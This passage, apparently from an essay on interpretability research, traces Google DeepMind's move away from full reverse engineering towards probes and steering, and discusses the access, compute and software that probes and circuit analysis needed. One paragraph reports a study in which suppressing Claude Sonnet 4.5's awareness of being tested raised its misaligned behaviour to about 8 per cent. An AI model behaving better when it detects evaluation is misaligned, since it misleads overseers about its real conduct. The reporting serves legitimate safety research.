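Nanda's team explained the change later that year in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by the progress of attempts at full reverse engineering, including their own. The obstacles they listed included superposition, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders and models' tendency to compensate for a removed component, all of which circuit researchers had met before. Newer models also reason in long chains and use outside tools, which makes their computation more complicated.

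Their main example was Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but the rate rose to about 8 per cent when the researchers subtracted a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. The vector exposed a flaw in the tests even though the researchers understood little about what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind now recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and steering, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

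The team called full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not claim it was impossible. Leo Gao defended that bet in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, arguing that when several explanations fit the behaviour, knowing the mechanism makes it easier to tell what is going on. He thinks the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. One commenter on the essay proposed going back to one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers and then four.

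This change of mind is weak evidence about why people chose probes in 2023. Nanda still described the goal as source code that year, and his team justifies the change partly on the grounds that recent models behave in ways earlier ones did not, which gives researchers more useful problems to work on. The change does show that circuits in large models remained difficult to study long after the first attempts.

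### Access and software

In 2022, few people could examine a model of about 70 billion parameters, though companies that trained such models could if they built the software. Researchers usually studied small models in notebooks, using short functions called hooks to read or replace activations during a run. That approach stops working when a model is spread over several computers. Anthropic's tool ran the model on a server and let researchers send their own functions to named points inside the model. The tool took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied on the company's other software, and Anthropic published a description without the code. DeepMind also had to adapt its code for the Chinchilla study.

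Researchers outside the organisation that trained a model needed open weights and enough memory to hold them. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fit on two of the 80-gigabyte GPUs then common in data centres, and a machine with eight of them could also hold BLOOM. A university group with access to one such machine could therefore study either model without working across several computers.

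Computing time was also manageable. One A100, a standard GPU of the period, can sustain roughly 100 trillion operations a second, so the forward passes for Gurnee and Tegmark's world map would take about nine minutes of GPU time. Patching each of 5,120 heads on 128 prompts of 50 tokens would take about 13 hours. Real runs are slower, but both were feasible. Automatic searches require more computation. Tigges and colleagues left the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their circuit search because of the computation required, but they were running four tasks on up to 154 versions of each model, and a single search would have required far less.

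Software slightly favoured probes. A probe needs only the residual stream, which passes between layers as a single vector. Circuit researchers also need the output of each attention head. Elhage and colleagues point out that models usually join the results of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix, because this is faster. The heads' separate outputs add up to the same total, but researchers have to write code to recover them.

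That was extra work, but it did not keep outsiders from studying attention heads in large models. Todd and colleagues, at Northeastern University, patched individual heads to build function vectors in Llama 2 70B within three months of its release. With open weights, anyone who could train a probe on the model could also have begun a circuit analysis. Limited access therefore explains why outsiders did so little of either kind of work on such models before 2022, but not why more of them chose probes than circuit analysis afterwards.

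Access mattered more once circuit analysis depended on trained replacement models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for attribution graphs. But researchers outside Anthropic still needed transcoders for the model they wanted to study, and ready-made ones existed only for models much smaller than Llama 2 70B.
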